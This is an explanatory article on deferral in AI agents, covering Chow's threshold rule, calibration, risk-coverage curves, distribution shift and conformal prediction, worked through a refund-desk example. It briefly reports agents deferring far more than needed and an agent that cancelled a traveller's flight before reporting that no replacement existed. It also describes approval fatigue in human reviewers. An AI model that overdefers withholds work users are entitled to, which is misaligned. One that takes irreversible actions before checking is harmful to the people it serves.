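# When AI agents defer to humans too often to be useful in unfamiliar settings

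## Deferral, coverage and risk

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, searching a database, issuing a payment or sending a message. An agent defers when it hands a decision to a person. Designers provide for deferral because agents make mistakes, some of them irreversible, and a person can often settle in a minute a case that the agent would get wrong. The idea dates back to at least the 1950s, when researchers in pattern recognition wrote about machines that could decline to classify an unclear character. Much of the theory of deferring agents still comes from that work on the "reject option".

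Deferring to humans is useful only if the agent still does enough of the work to be worth having, the cases it passes on are the ones where a person's help makes a difference, and the person reviews them properly. These conditions are harder to meet in a setting unlike the one in which developers trained and tuned the agent. There, the agent may hand over nearly everything, or it may hand over too little because it is overconfident.

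### What deferral looks like

The lightest form of deferral is a clarifying question. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a short question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. It then finishes the job itself.

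When an agent shows a permission prompt, it has already chosen an action, and the person only allows or blocks it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally worked this way. Its default settings required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

An agent can also decline to answer. Under the CHAP proposal, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence says it is abstaining and gives a category of reason, such as too little evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The coordinating software then escalates to a suitable person. In a full handover, the person takes over the task as well as the decision. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagined a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the driver to take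 the wheel.

Some researchers define deferral more narrowly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates it from clarification because an agent that asks a question keeps control of the task. The survey also says the two suit different kinds of doubt. A question helps when the request is ambiguous, while passing the case on, or looking something up, helps when the agent lacks a fact. The distinction is real, but every form of turning to a person takes some of that person's time and attention. Where those are scarce, it makes sense to count every form as deferral.

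Agents also stop for reasons other than doubt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it next stops. In 35% of cases the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 21% it was seeking diagnostic information or test results. In another 13% it was trying to clarify a vague request, in 12% it was requesting missing credentials or access, and in 11% it was seeking approval before an action. An agent without a password has to stop however sure it is of its plan, so better confidence estimates would not prevent stops for missing credentials or access.

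When an agent stops also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, sorts the occasions for holding back into eight kinds. Five are visible before the agent acts: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes, or tools that cannot do the job. The other three (a failing tool, conflicting evidence, an emerging risk) appear only during the work. Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a traveller's flight, discover that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report the problem. They do not score this as abstention, because by then the traveller has no flight.

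### Confidence scores, coverage and selective risk

To defer selectively, an agent needs some estimate of whether it is right. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of the agent's chance of being right on a case, made by the agent or a separate monitor. It can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, from asking the model how confident it is, or from the agreement among several attempts at the same question. The agent acts if the score s is at or above a threshold τ, and defers if s < τ.

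Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For every value p that the scores take, a calibrated agent satisfies

Pr(correct | s = p) = p

so that 90% of the cases scored 0.9 turn out right. This is a weaker property than it sounds. As Lin and colleagues note, an agent that gives every case the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, and its scores say nothing about which cases to pass on. Useful scores must also rank the cases, with the likelier successes higher.

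Two quantities describe how the agent performs at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Take n cases, and let g = 1 where the agent acts and 0 where it defers, and e = 1 where its answer is wrong (or would have been) and 0 where it is right. Then

coverage φ = (sum of g) ÷ n

selective risk R = (sum of e × g) ÷ (sum of g)

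and the deferral rate is 1 − φ. An agent that defers everything has a coverage of zero and no selective risk at all, since it has no handled cases on which to err.

Coverage and risk depend on the cases as much as on the agent. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an agent meets in use and those its developers trained or tuned it on. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) keeps the same formulas for coverage and risk under such a shift but averages over the new cases instead of the old ones. It distinguishes two kinds of shift. In the first, the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, as when an agent tuned on refund requests in English starts to receive them in Portuguese. In the second, the right answer is not one the system can give, as when an agent that can only pay or refuse receives a request it should report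 as fraud. The agent will get every case of the second kind wrong unless it defers.

### Chow's rule

How low should confidence fall before an agent defers? Suppose that a wrong action costs E (the error cost), that having a person handle one case costs the smaller amount L (the labour cost), and that the person always gets it right. On a case where the agent has probability p of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and deferring costs L. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

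(1 − p) × E > L, that is, when p < 1 − L/E

and the best threshold is one minus the labour cost divided by the error cost. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum way for a recognition system to reject doubtful inputs. In the usual statement an error costs 1 and a rejection costs some fraction λ, which makes the threshold 1 − λ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the version with two costs for agents built on language models, and prove that with calibrated scores any other threshold costs more. (Strictly, it costs more only if some cases have scores between the two thresholds.)

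The formula for the threshold does not include the agent's skill. The threshold is 0.75 if the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times. A weaker agent has more cases that fall below the threshold.

The rule also doesn't require a full set of accurate probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where it is enough to know that confidence exceeds 0.8. An inaccurate score changes the decision only if it falls on the wrong side of that threshold.

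When errors put scores on the wrong side of the threshold, Chow's rule may no longer be the best one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed this for estimated probabilities that contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analyze the simplest kind of error, a constant bias μ added to every score. An agent that compares p + μ with τ in effect compares p with τ − μ. An overconfident agent therefore acts too often and an underconfident one defers too often, and the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

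If the person is right with probability q rather than always, the expected loss from deferring is L + (1 − q) × E, and the threshold drops to q − L/E. "Learning to defer", a later line of research that Lin and colleagues discuss alongside Chow's rule, uses this reasoning. The agent hands a case to the person when the person is likely to do better by enough to outweigh the loss from asking. It keeps a case if the person would do no better, even when it is very unsure.

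### A refund desk

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. A wrong decision costs the shop $20 and a human review costs $2, so the confidence threshold for deferring is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The agent is 98% accurate on the 800 easy requests and 70% accurate on the 200 hard ones. It is calibrated on both, giving each easy request a score of 0.98 and each hard one 0.70. This example assumes that human reviewers make no errors and leaves out the cost of running the agent.

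The agent handles the 800 easy requests and defers the 200 hard ones. It makes 16 errors (2% of 800), which cost $320, and the reviews cost $400, for a total of $720 a day. If it never deferred, it would make another 60 errors on the hard requests, and the 76 errors would cost $1,520. If people handled every request, it would cost $2,000. Deferring saves money only on the hard requests, where the expected cost of an error is $6 if the agent acts and a review costs $2. On an easy request, the expected cost of an error is 40 cents, less than the cost of a review.

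Coverage here is 0.8 and selective risk is 2%. The risk is lower than the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 might suggest because the threshold is the minimum certainty for a case the agent keeps, and most of the cases it keeps are more certain than that.

Even a fairly poor estimate of the cost of an error can give the same result. Any threshold above 0.70 and no higher than 0.98 splits the requests in the same way, so with reviews at $2, the shop could estimate the cost of an error at anywhere from about $7 to $100 and get the same behaviour. Above $100, the threshold rises past 0.98 and the easy requests should go to reviewers too. An agent that then hands over all 1,000 requests is applying the rule correctly, so a very high deferral rate doesn't prove that the agent is faulty.

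Calibration also lets the shop predict its errors without checking any decisions. If 800 cases are each scored 0.98, it can expect 16 mistakes. Chow similarly observed in 1970 that the error rate of an optimum system can be derived from how its rejection rate varies with the threshold. If the scores are not calibrated, the shop can no longer predict its errors from them.

### The risk–coverage curve

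Often nobody can state the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot's disengagement. One can still compare results across all thresholds. At a threshold of zero, the agent handles every case. As the threshold rises, the agent defers the lowest-scoring cases first and coverage falls. Selective risk falls too if the scores rank the cases well. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

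The refund agent has only two scores, so its curve has only two points: a risk of 7.6% at full coverage and 2% at 80% coverage. Systems with finer scores have more points, so their curves are closer to continuous. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its error rate at several thresholds. The rate was 5.7% at 98% coverage, 2.6% at 90%, and 0.9% at 79%.

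A risk-coverage curve depends on the confidence score as well as the system. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores for rejecting a network's doubtful answers on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when the score was the network's highest output probability, and more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

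*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best possible one, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. If a system's overall accuracy is a, its accuracy on handled cases is then 100% up to a coverage of a, and a divided by the coverage beyond that. The refund agent is right on 92.4% of all requests. With perfect ranking, it would defer exactly the 76 requests it would get wrong, and cost the shop $152 a day instead of the actual $720. It may be impossible to eliminate all of that difference, because some requests are ambiguous on any evidence the agent could have, so no score can rank them reliably.

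Chow's rule picks the cheapest point on the curve. In the notation above, the average cost per case is

E × R × φ + L × (1 − φ)

which for the refund agent comes to 72 cents. An organisation that cannot fill in E and L has to choose its point some other way. It can set a ceiling on selective risk and take the highest coverage that respects it, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses under the name of the bounded-improvement model. Geifman and El-Yaniv's own method does this with a statistical guarantee, for new cases that resemble the old. Or it can fix the coverage, perhaps because it has only so many reviewers, and minimise the risk.

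A limit on selective risk can look prudent and still be expensive. If the refund shop accepts a selective risk of 5%, the agent can keep 96 of the hard requests, picked at random, and stay within the limit. It makes about 45 errors, and the reviewers see 104 requests. The day costs $1,104, which is $384 more than the shop needed to spend.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can look excellent even when the agent makes poor deferral decisions. If every score at the refund desk drops by 0.10, the easy requests get 0.88 and the hard ones 0.60. The order and the curve stay the same, and a threshold of 0.8 would still keep the day's cost at $720. But the threshold is 0.9, so the agent defers all 1,000 requests at a cost of $2,000. If the scores are instead distorted upward, to 0.99 and 0.92, the agent defers nothing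 and the cost is $1,520.

AUROC, the standard measure of ranking, does not reflect any of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is about 0.82 for all three versions of the refund agent.

Recalibration can repair this fault by checking a sample of decisions against the correct answers and adjusting the scores to match. It can do little about poor ranking. Rabanser and Papernot show that if an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the agent handles the same cases at any given coverage. In their experiments with image classifiers, a common method called temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but barely changed the accuracy–coverage curve. Averaging several independently trained networks, which reorders the cases, helped most.

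An agent with the opposite fault scores every refund request at 0.924. It is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would not help. It never defers at a threshold of 0.9, but defers every request once the threshold is above 0.924. Because every request gets the same score, no threshold can separate the hard requests from the easy ones.

### Three ways deferral becomes useless

Deferral becomes useless when the agent hands over nearly everything, when it hands over the wrong cases, or when the people who receive the cases stop examining them. At the refund desk the extreme versions would cost this much:

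| What happens | Requests deferred | Errors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defers the 200 hard requests | 200 | 16 | $720 |
| Agent never defers | 0 | 76 | $1,520 |
| Agent defers everything | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Agent defers 200 requests at random | 200 | about 61 | $1,616 |
| Agent defers the 200 hard requests, reviewers approve whatever it proposed | 200 | 76 | $1,920 |

An agent that defers every decision does no damage of its own, but as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe, it also never reduces the human workload, which was the point of having it. A coding agent that defers too often keeps interrupting its user. Anthropic conceded that Claude Code's cautious defaults prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats frequent abstention as a symptom to investigate. Possible causes include missing tools, gaps in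 the knowledge base, unclear policies and badly set limits on the agent's autonomy. Several of these lie outside the agent, so a better confidence score would not fix them.

Deferring the wrong cases is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in the deferral rate. The agent that picks 200 requests at random has the same 20% rate as the one that picks the hard ones. Yet deferring at random costs more than never deferring, because a review costs $2 and the average request carries $1.52 of expected error. Liu and colleagues built their test around this problem. Each of its 263 tasks comes in two versions that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one and hold back in the other, and it gets credit only for handling both correctly. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored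 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

The last row of the table no longer assumes that reviewers are faultless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" over and over gradually stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because the company published it while arguing for replacing manual approval and says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. The catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer stops, is a better measure. It is zero in the table's last row, where the shop pays for 200 reviews and all 76 errors still go through. The reviews would presumably cost less than $2 each, though,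 because approving without reading is quicker.

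## How a changed setting breaks the confidence signal

The refund agent saves its shop money because four requests in five are easy and because its scores match its accuracy. Either may stop being true if the shop starts selling in another country, adds a line of goods or rewrites its returns policy. The threshold of 0.9 is still correct after such a change, since it depends only on what errors and reviews cost, but the scores the agent compares with it may no longer match its accuracy.

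### What can change

In the mildest case, only the mix of inputs changes, and the right decision on any particular request stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If each score reflects that request's own chance of success, a new mix only moves more requests to one side of the threshold. But calibration is a property of a group of requests, so it can fail when the group's make-up changes. The agent that scored every request at 0.924 was calibrated while 80% of the requests were easy. If only 20% are easy, its accuracy falls to 75.6% and the same score is far too high, although the agent treats each request exactly as before.

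Thresholds set to meet a target, rather than derived from the costs, are even more fragile. Under its 5% limit on selective risk, the shop let the agent keep 96 of its 200 hard requests, or 48%. If the mix becomes 200 easy requests and 800 hard ones, the same practice leaves the agent with 584 requests, of which it gets about 119 wrong, a selective risk of 20%. A threshold that used to send reviewers 200 cases a day, by deferring every hard request, now sends them 800.

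The frequency of outcomes can also change. Suppose that one request in 20 is fraudulent at home and one in four in the new market, while honest requests and fraudulent ones each look the way they always did. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty given the features = overall odds of honesty × Pr(features | honest) ÷ Pr(features | fraudulent)

Take a request whose features are equally common in both groups. It is honest with probability 0.95 at home and 0.75 in the new market, but the agent still scores it 0.95 and pays. Now take one whose features are 57 times as common among frauds. It is fraudulent with probability 0.75 at home and 0.95 in the new market, so the agent could safely refuse it, yet it defers. A single change has made the agent overconfident when it pays and underconfident when it refuses. A shop that knows the new fraud rate can correct the scores with the same formula. (Many writers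 call this "label shift". Liang and colleagues use that term for something else, cases whose right answer is not among the system's options.)

The hardest change to notice is one in which decisions are correct. Suppose the shop stops refunding opened software, and the new rule reverses the correct decision on 100 of the original 800 easy requests. The agent still gives its decisions on them a confidence of 0.98, but gets about 98 of them wrong. The day's cost rises from $720 to $2,640, while the deferral rate stays at exactly 20%. A monitor that examines only requests can't detect the change, because the requests look the same as before.

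Physical systems also drift this way. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of putting a 95% interval around a prediction. One of its seven datasets comes from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, with models trained on readings from before December and used through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the sensor's response and the carbon monoxide in the air. In each month from December to March, one model's intervals contained the true value in only 69–74% of hours, compared with at least 93% of held-out earlier hours.

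### The refund desk in a new market

If the agent's scores remain accurate under the new mix of 200 easy requests and 800 hard ones, it handles the easy requests with 4 errors and defers the rest. The day costs $80 in errors and $1,600 in reviews, for a total of $1,680. That is only $320 less than having people do everything, compared with savings of $1,280 a day in the old market. The agent is still deferring correctly, because it isn't good enough at this work to take on more of it, and lowering the threshold would raise the total cost.

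Suppose the agent also scores the hard requests at 0.95 but is still 70% accurate on them. Every score is above the threshold, so the agent defers nothing. It makes 244 errors, and the day costs $4,880, nearly two and a half times the cost of an all-human desk. This would look like progress on a dashboard, because the deferral rate would fall from 20% to zero and the average score would rise from 0.924 to 0.956.

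The confidence scores could also be too low. If the easy requests scored 0.88, as in the earlier example, the agent would again hand all 1,000 requests to a human.

| Scores in the new market | Requests deferred | Errors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 800 | 4 | $1,680 |
| Too high on hard requests | 0 | 244 | $4,880 |
| Too low on easy requests | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 |

Overconfidence wastes $3,200 here and underconfidence $320. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen, but the asymmetry holds wherever errors cost much more than reviews. A needless review wastes at most the $2 it costs, while an unwarranted action can lose $20. This gives designers a reason to err towards deferral, at least as long as reviewers keep paying attention.

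### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar cases

Ordinary training does not penalise a neural network for high confidence on kinds of cases that never occur in its training set. The standard confidence score for a classifier is its highest output probability. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two possible answers, a gap of 2 between the raw scores gives the leading answer 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Networks built from the most common type of unit extrapolate in straight lines beyond their data, as Lawal and colleagues note. The gap can therefore keep widening as cases move further from the training set, which pushes the probability towards one even though no evidence supports the increase.

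Models built from decision trees fail differently. Beyond the edge of its training data, a tree repeats the last value it learned, and its interval comes from that same edge of the data. Lawal and colleagues trained such models to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. Two of the models predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Intervals from the tree-based models contained the true value for only 2–4% of the buildings.

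A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, can instead be too uncertain. This benchmark tested one with default settings on ship engines running at speeds above the training range. Its intervals contained the true value in every test case, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values. A user would learn nothing from intervals that wide, so the model was no more useful than one that deferred every case.

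In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the classic measurement of how quickly calibration decays. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images with 16 kinds of blur, noise and other damage at five strengths, for 80 distortions in all. They scored calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a plain network on CIFAR-10, the median gap across the distortions was 0.127, and in the worst quarter of them it was at least 0.288. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180. Averaging the predictions of ten independently trained networks did better, at 0.037 and 0.110.

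Recalibration on familiar data helped, but the benefit faded as the distortion grew. Ovadia and colleagues also tested records of clicks on online advertisements, imitating drift by replacing some of the category values at random. There, temperature scaling slightly widened the median gap, from 0.097 to 0.113.

Their most sobering result came from classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested on a mix of those classes and 60 others. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences it scored at 0.9 confidence or higher. An agent with the refund desk's threshold would have acted on all of those sequences. The classifiers were small networks by present standards, but the language models behind today's agents also have calibration problems, which later tests of escalation measure directly.

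### When familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together

An agent in use is more likely to meet a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases than unfamiliar ones alone. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied such a mix in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out a span of text. They then tested it on an equal mix of these questions and questions from one of five other collections, which included news stories and trivia. The model answered 81% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, but its accuracy on the other collections ranged from 18% to 48%.

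The model's confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough. When its highest output probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The underconfidence on familiar questions is partly an artefact of the test, which accepted several wordings of an answer when the training data gave only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one wording, the underconfidence disappeared but the overconfidence on unfamiliar questions remained. With one threshold for both groups, the model deferred too many of the questions it could answer and too few of those it couldn't.

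To keep 80% accuracy overall on the questions it answered, the system could answer only 48% of the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. A perfect ranking of the same model's answers would have allowed it to answer 75%. Of the questions it did answer, it got 92% of the familiar ones right but only 58% of the unfamiliar ones.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether the first one was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data included a collection of unfamiliar questions, but never the collection used in the test. This raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy, closing a little under a third of the gap to a perfect ranking. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question evidently helped with other kinds. The benefit was largest when the collections were similar, and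 nothing helped much with questions that require combining several facts.

The advantage almost disappeared when every question came from one source. A confidence score can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar cases and still rank them well against each other. The poor calibration causes problems when the same threshold is applied to a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

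Detecting unfamiliar cases and passing them all to a person works poorly as a rule for deferring, because the model won't necessarily get an unfamiliar case wrong. Researchers have built many tools for detecting such cases, known as outlier or out-of-distribution detectors.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by retraining the small model that predicted errors to predict instead whether a question came from the familiar collection. They kept its design, features and training data the same. At 80% accuracy, the system could then answer 38% of the questions, ten percentage points fewer than with the plain output probability, because the detector rejected unfamiliar questions that the model would have answered correctly.

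Suppose 800 of the refund desk's 1,000 requests in a day come from a new country, and the agent is 98% accurate on half of these and 70% accurate on the rest. The other 200 are easy requests from home. With accurate confidence scores, the agent would defer the 400 harder requests, and the day would cost $1,040. If a detector flags every foreign request, the agent defers all 800, which raises the cost to $1,680 and makes 400 people with ordinary requests wait for a reviewer because their paperwork looks odd.

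Liang and colleagues point out that even a flawless detector would not defer the familiar cases that the system gets wrong. In the shop's original market, the hard requests are as familiar as the easy ones, so such a detector would defer nothing and the day would cost $1,520.

When the right answer is not among the system's options, any action is an error, so detecting such a case is reason enough to defer. Most research on detectors concerns this situation, and it would be a mistake to apply its success rates to agents whose new cases are merely unusual.

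### Simple scores against elaborate ones

What should a score measure, if not familiarity? Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, answer with a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Of all the rules that defer a given share of the cases the model would get right, the rule that lets the fewest errors through ranks cases by the ratio

p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is how common a case like x is among those the model gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those the model gets wrong. A strange case is rare in both groups, and the ratio can still be high or low. This is why strangeness alone is a poor guide.

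Nobody can observe the ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it. They record where the training cases lie in the network's internal representation, separately for right and wrong predictions, and check whether a new case lies closer to the successes or to the failures. They also prove that the highest predicted probability alone gives the best possible ranking if it equals the chance of being right on each input, but that condition usually fails after a shift.

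They tested the idea on ImageNet and six altered versions of it, including drawings and deliberately difficult photographs, and on Amazon product reviews. The test sets mixed familiar cases with shifted ones. In the table, 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking no better than chance. The image figures are for a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written labels. The review figures are for the shifted test set.

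| Confidence score | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Gap between the two highest raw scores | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Closeness to training cases | 0.474 | 0.711 |
| Closeness to successes compared with failures | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| Best combination | 0.163 | 0.387 |

Simple scores work well here. On images, the gap between the two highest raw scores, which Liang and colleagues proposed and which takes one subtraction to compute, achieves more than four-fifths of the best combination's improvement over the highest probability. On reviews, the highest probability nearly ties with the best combination, and the raw gap does slightly worse than either. The familiarity score, which measures closeness to training cases, does badly on both images and reviews. Energy, a score popular in outlier detection, came out at 1.15 on images, worse than deferring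 at random. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the highest probability similarly beat scores trained specially for abstention.

These figures measure only ranking, though. Chow's rule needs a probability, so a developer must convert the raw gap into one before applying the rule. The developer fits that conversion on data from the source setting, and experiments by Ovadia and colleagues show that such fits become less accurate when the setting changes.

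### Conformal prediction and its other "coverage"

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers rather than a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, so the method seems to offer a solution.

At the refund desk, the shop would start by collecting n past requests whose correct decisions it knows. For each, it computes one minus the probability the agent gave to the correct decision, so the value is high when the agent favored the wrong one. It sorts these values and takes the k-th smallest as a cutoff, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted failure rate. With 99 past requests and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. For a new request, the set includes each decision for which one minus the agent's probability is at or below the cutoff. If the set contains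 only "pay", the agent pays. If it contains both decisions or neither, the agent defers.

The literature calls the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but a deferring agent's coverage is the share of cases it handles itself. A system that always lists every possible answer has a conformal coverage of 100% and handles no cases itself. "Set coverage" is a clearer name for the conformal kind. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the set coverage guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model, but an inaccurate or overconfident model can make the sets uninformative or unreliable.

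Deferrals can be frequent even before the setting changes. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies a conformal filter to claims about which objects a picture contains. The filter had to abstain on more than 80% of the claims to keep false ones below 5% of those it let through.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change any probabilities. A changed setting violates this, and a change in the system's own behaviour can too. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, the guarantee no longer held once the filter could zoom in for a second look, and recalibrating the whole procedure restored it.

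Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied three families of models that match pictures to labels (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP). They calibrated the models on 25,000 ImageNet photographs for 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels a model gives for a picture should contain the right one 90% of the time. They then tested the models on drawings of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage fell only to about 86%. But for 10–12% of the object classes it was below 70%, which chance would almost never produce with 50 drawings per class, and for the worst classes it was zero. The average stayed high because the sets nearly always contained the right label when the model's first choice was already correct.

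Nothing Sharma and Dutta measured on the photographs predicted which classes would fail on the drawings. For CLIP, a class's set coverage on drawings correlated at 0.70 with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class, but at only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Raising the coverage target helped little. With a target of 99.9%, coverage for CLIP's worst class reached only 31%, and the average set contained 453 labels. Larger models were more accurate but left about the same share of classes below 70% coverage. The shift accounts for only part of this unevenness, because a guarantee of average coverage allows coverage to vary between classes even without a shift. On photographs of cars, with no shift, CLIP's set coverage was 90% overall but 18% for its worst class.

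The sets did help as a rule for deferring. When Sharma and Dutta had the models keep only the drawings with five or fewer labels in the set, set coverage on those drawings returned to 88–90%, and the models kept between 47% and 74% of the drawings. Set coverage counts how often the right label is anywhere in the set, not how often it is the model's first choice. SigLIP, which kept the most drawings, had the right label as its first choice on 77% of those it kept, so an agent acting on that first choice would have a selective risk of 23%. Ranking the drawings by the model's highest probability worked as well as ranking them by set size, with set coverage within about one percentage point.

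### How much a cautious method defers

Lawal and colleagues split each of their benchmark's seven datasets in three ways to show what happens as a shift becomes more severe. In the first split, training and test cases came from the same conditions. In the mild shift, the test cases were skewed towards one end of the range, such as older concrete or hotter days, but still overlapped with the training cases. In the hard shift, the test cases lay wholly outside the training range or belonged to a regime absent from the training data, such as a new type of engine fault.

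Under the original conditions, the conformal methods' 95% intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hard shift, the average share of intervals containing the true value fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. No method was reliably better than the rest. One common approach, training several networks and measuring their disagreement, still ranked its errors fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between the width of the interval and the size of the error. But its intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. The networks disagreed more where their errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow.

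The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and abstains by returning an infinite interval when too few do. Under the hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new cases lay outside the training range. Handing over nearly everything is defensible here, because no method that learns only from the old setting can guarantee anything about a region it has no data from. But the few answers it gave were not always safe. On old concrete it answered 3% of cases, about eight in each run, and its intervals contained the truth for 67% of those.

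Much of the method's abstention under the mild shift came simply from having too few relevant calibration cases. The formula for k implies that a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of cases. Reweighting reduces the effective number because cases unlike the new ones hardly count. That number fell to 12 on a dataset about buildings, where the method abstained on 54% of cases, and to 7 on one about yachts, where it abstained on 76%. When Lawal and colleagues repeated the test using exact weights, which reflected precisely how the setting had changed, the method abstained slightly more often than with estimated weights, on 28% of cases instead of 26%. Reducing the deferrals would have required more calibration cases from the relevant part of the range.

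Lawal and colleagues also found that testing on the old data did little to help developers pick the best method and settings for the hard shift. Improvements on held-out source data correlated with improvements under the original conditions (0.33) and the mild shift (0.40). Under the hard shift, the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned version beat the default 49% of the time.

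## What can be guaranteed about errors and abstentions

Under the hard shift in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, the methods either gave intervals that were too narrow or abstained on most cases. Learning theory can show how far a better method could avoid both problems, because its limits apply to every possible method.

### A threshold with a guarantee

When new cases resemble old ones, a developer can keep selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The developer supplies m labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, the limit on selective risk, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

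The procedure sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose N cases score at or above it and the classifier gets e of them wrong. The true error rate could be higher than e/N, because the sample may have been a lucky one. The procedure therefore finds the rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

Pr(e or fewer errors in N cases, if the true rate is b) = δ/k

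If b is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each try halves the range left to search, so k = log₂ m (rounded up) tries are enough. Dividing δ by k allows for the chance that any try gives a misleading result.

Tight limits need a lot of labelled data. With 5,000 cases and δ = 0.001, k is 13, and the procedure needs at least 943 accepted cases to certify an error rate of at most 1%, even if the classifier gets all of them right. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 cases from CIFAR-10 to set thresholds for target error rates from 1% to 6%. On about 5,000 other cases, the error rate stayed below the certified limit every time. On ImageNet, they could guarantee that the right label was among the network's top five predictions at least 98% of the time, while accepting almost 60% of the photographs.

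The guarantee limits errors but not how often the agent abstains. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, there may be no threshold that meets the target error rate, and the limit that the procedure certifies can be far above that target.

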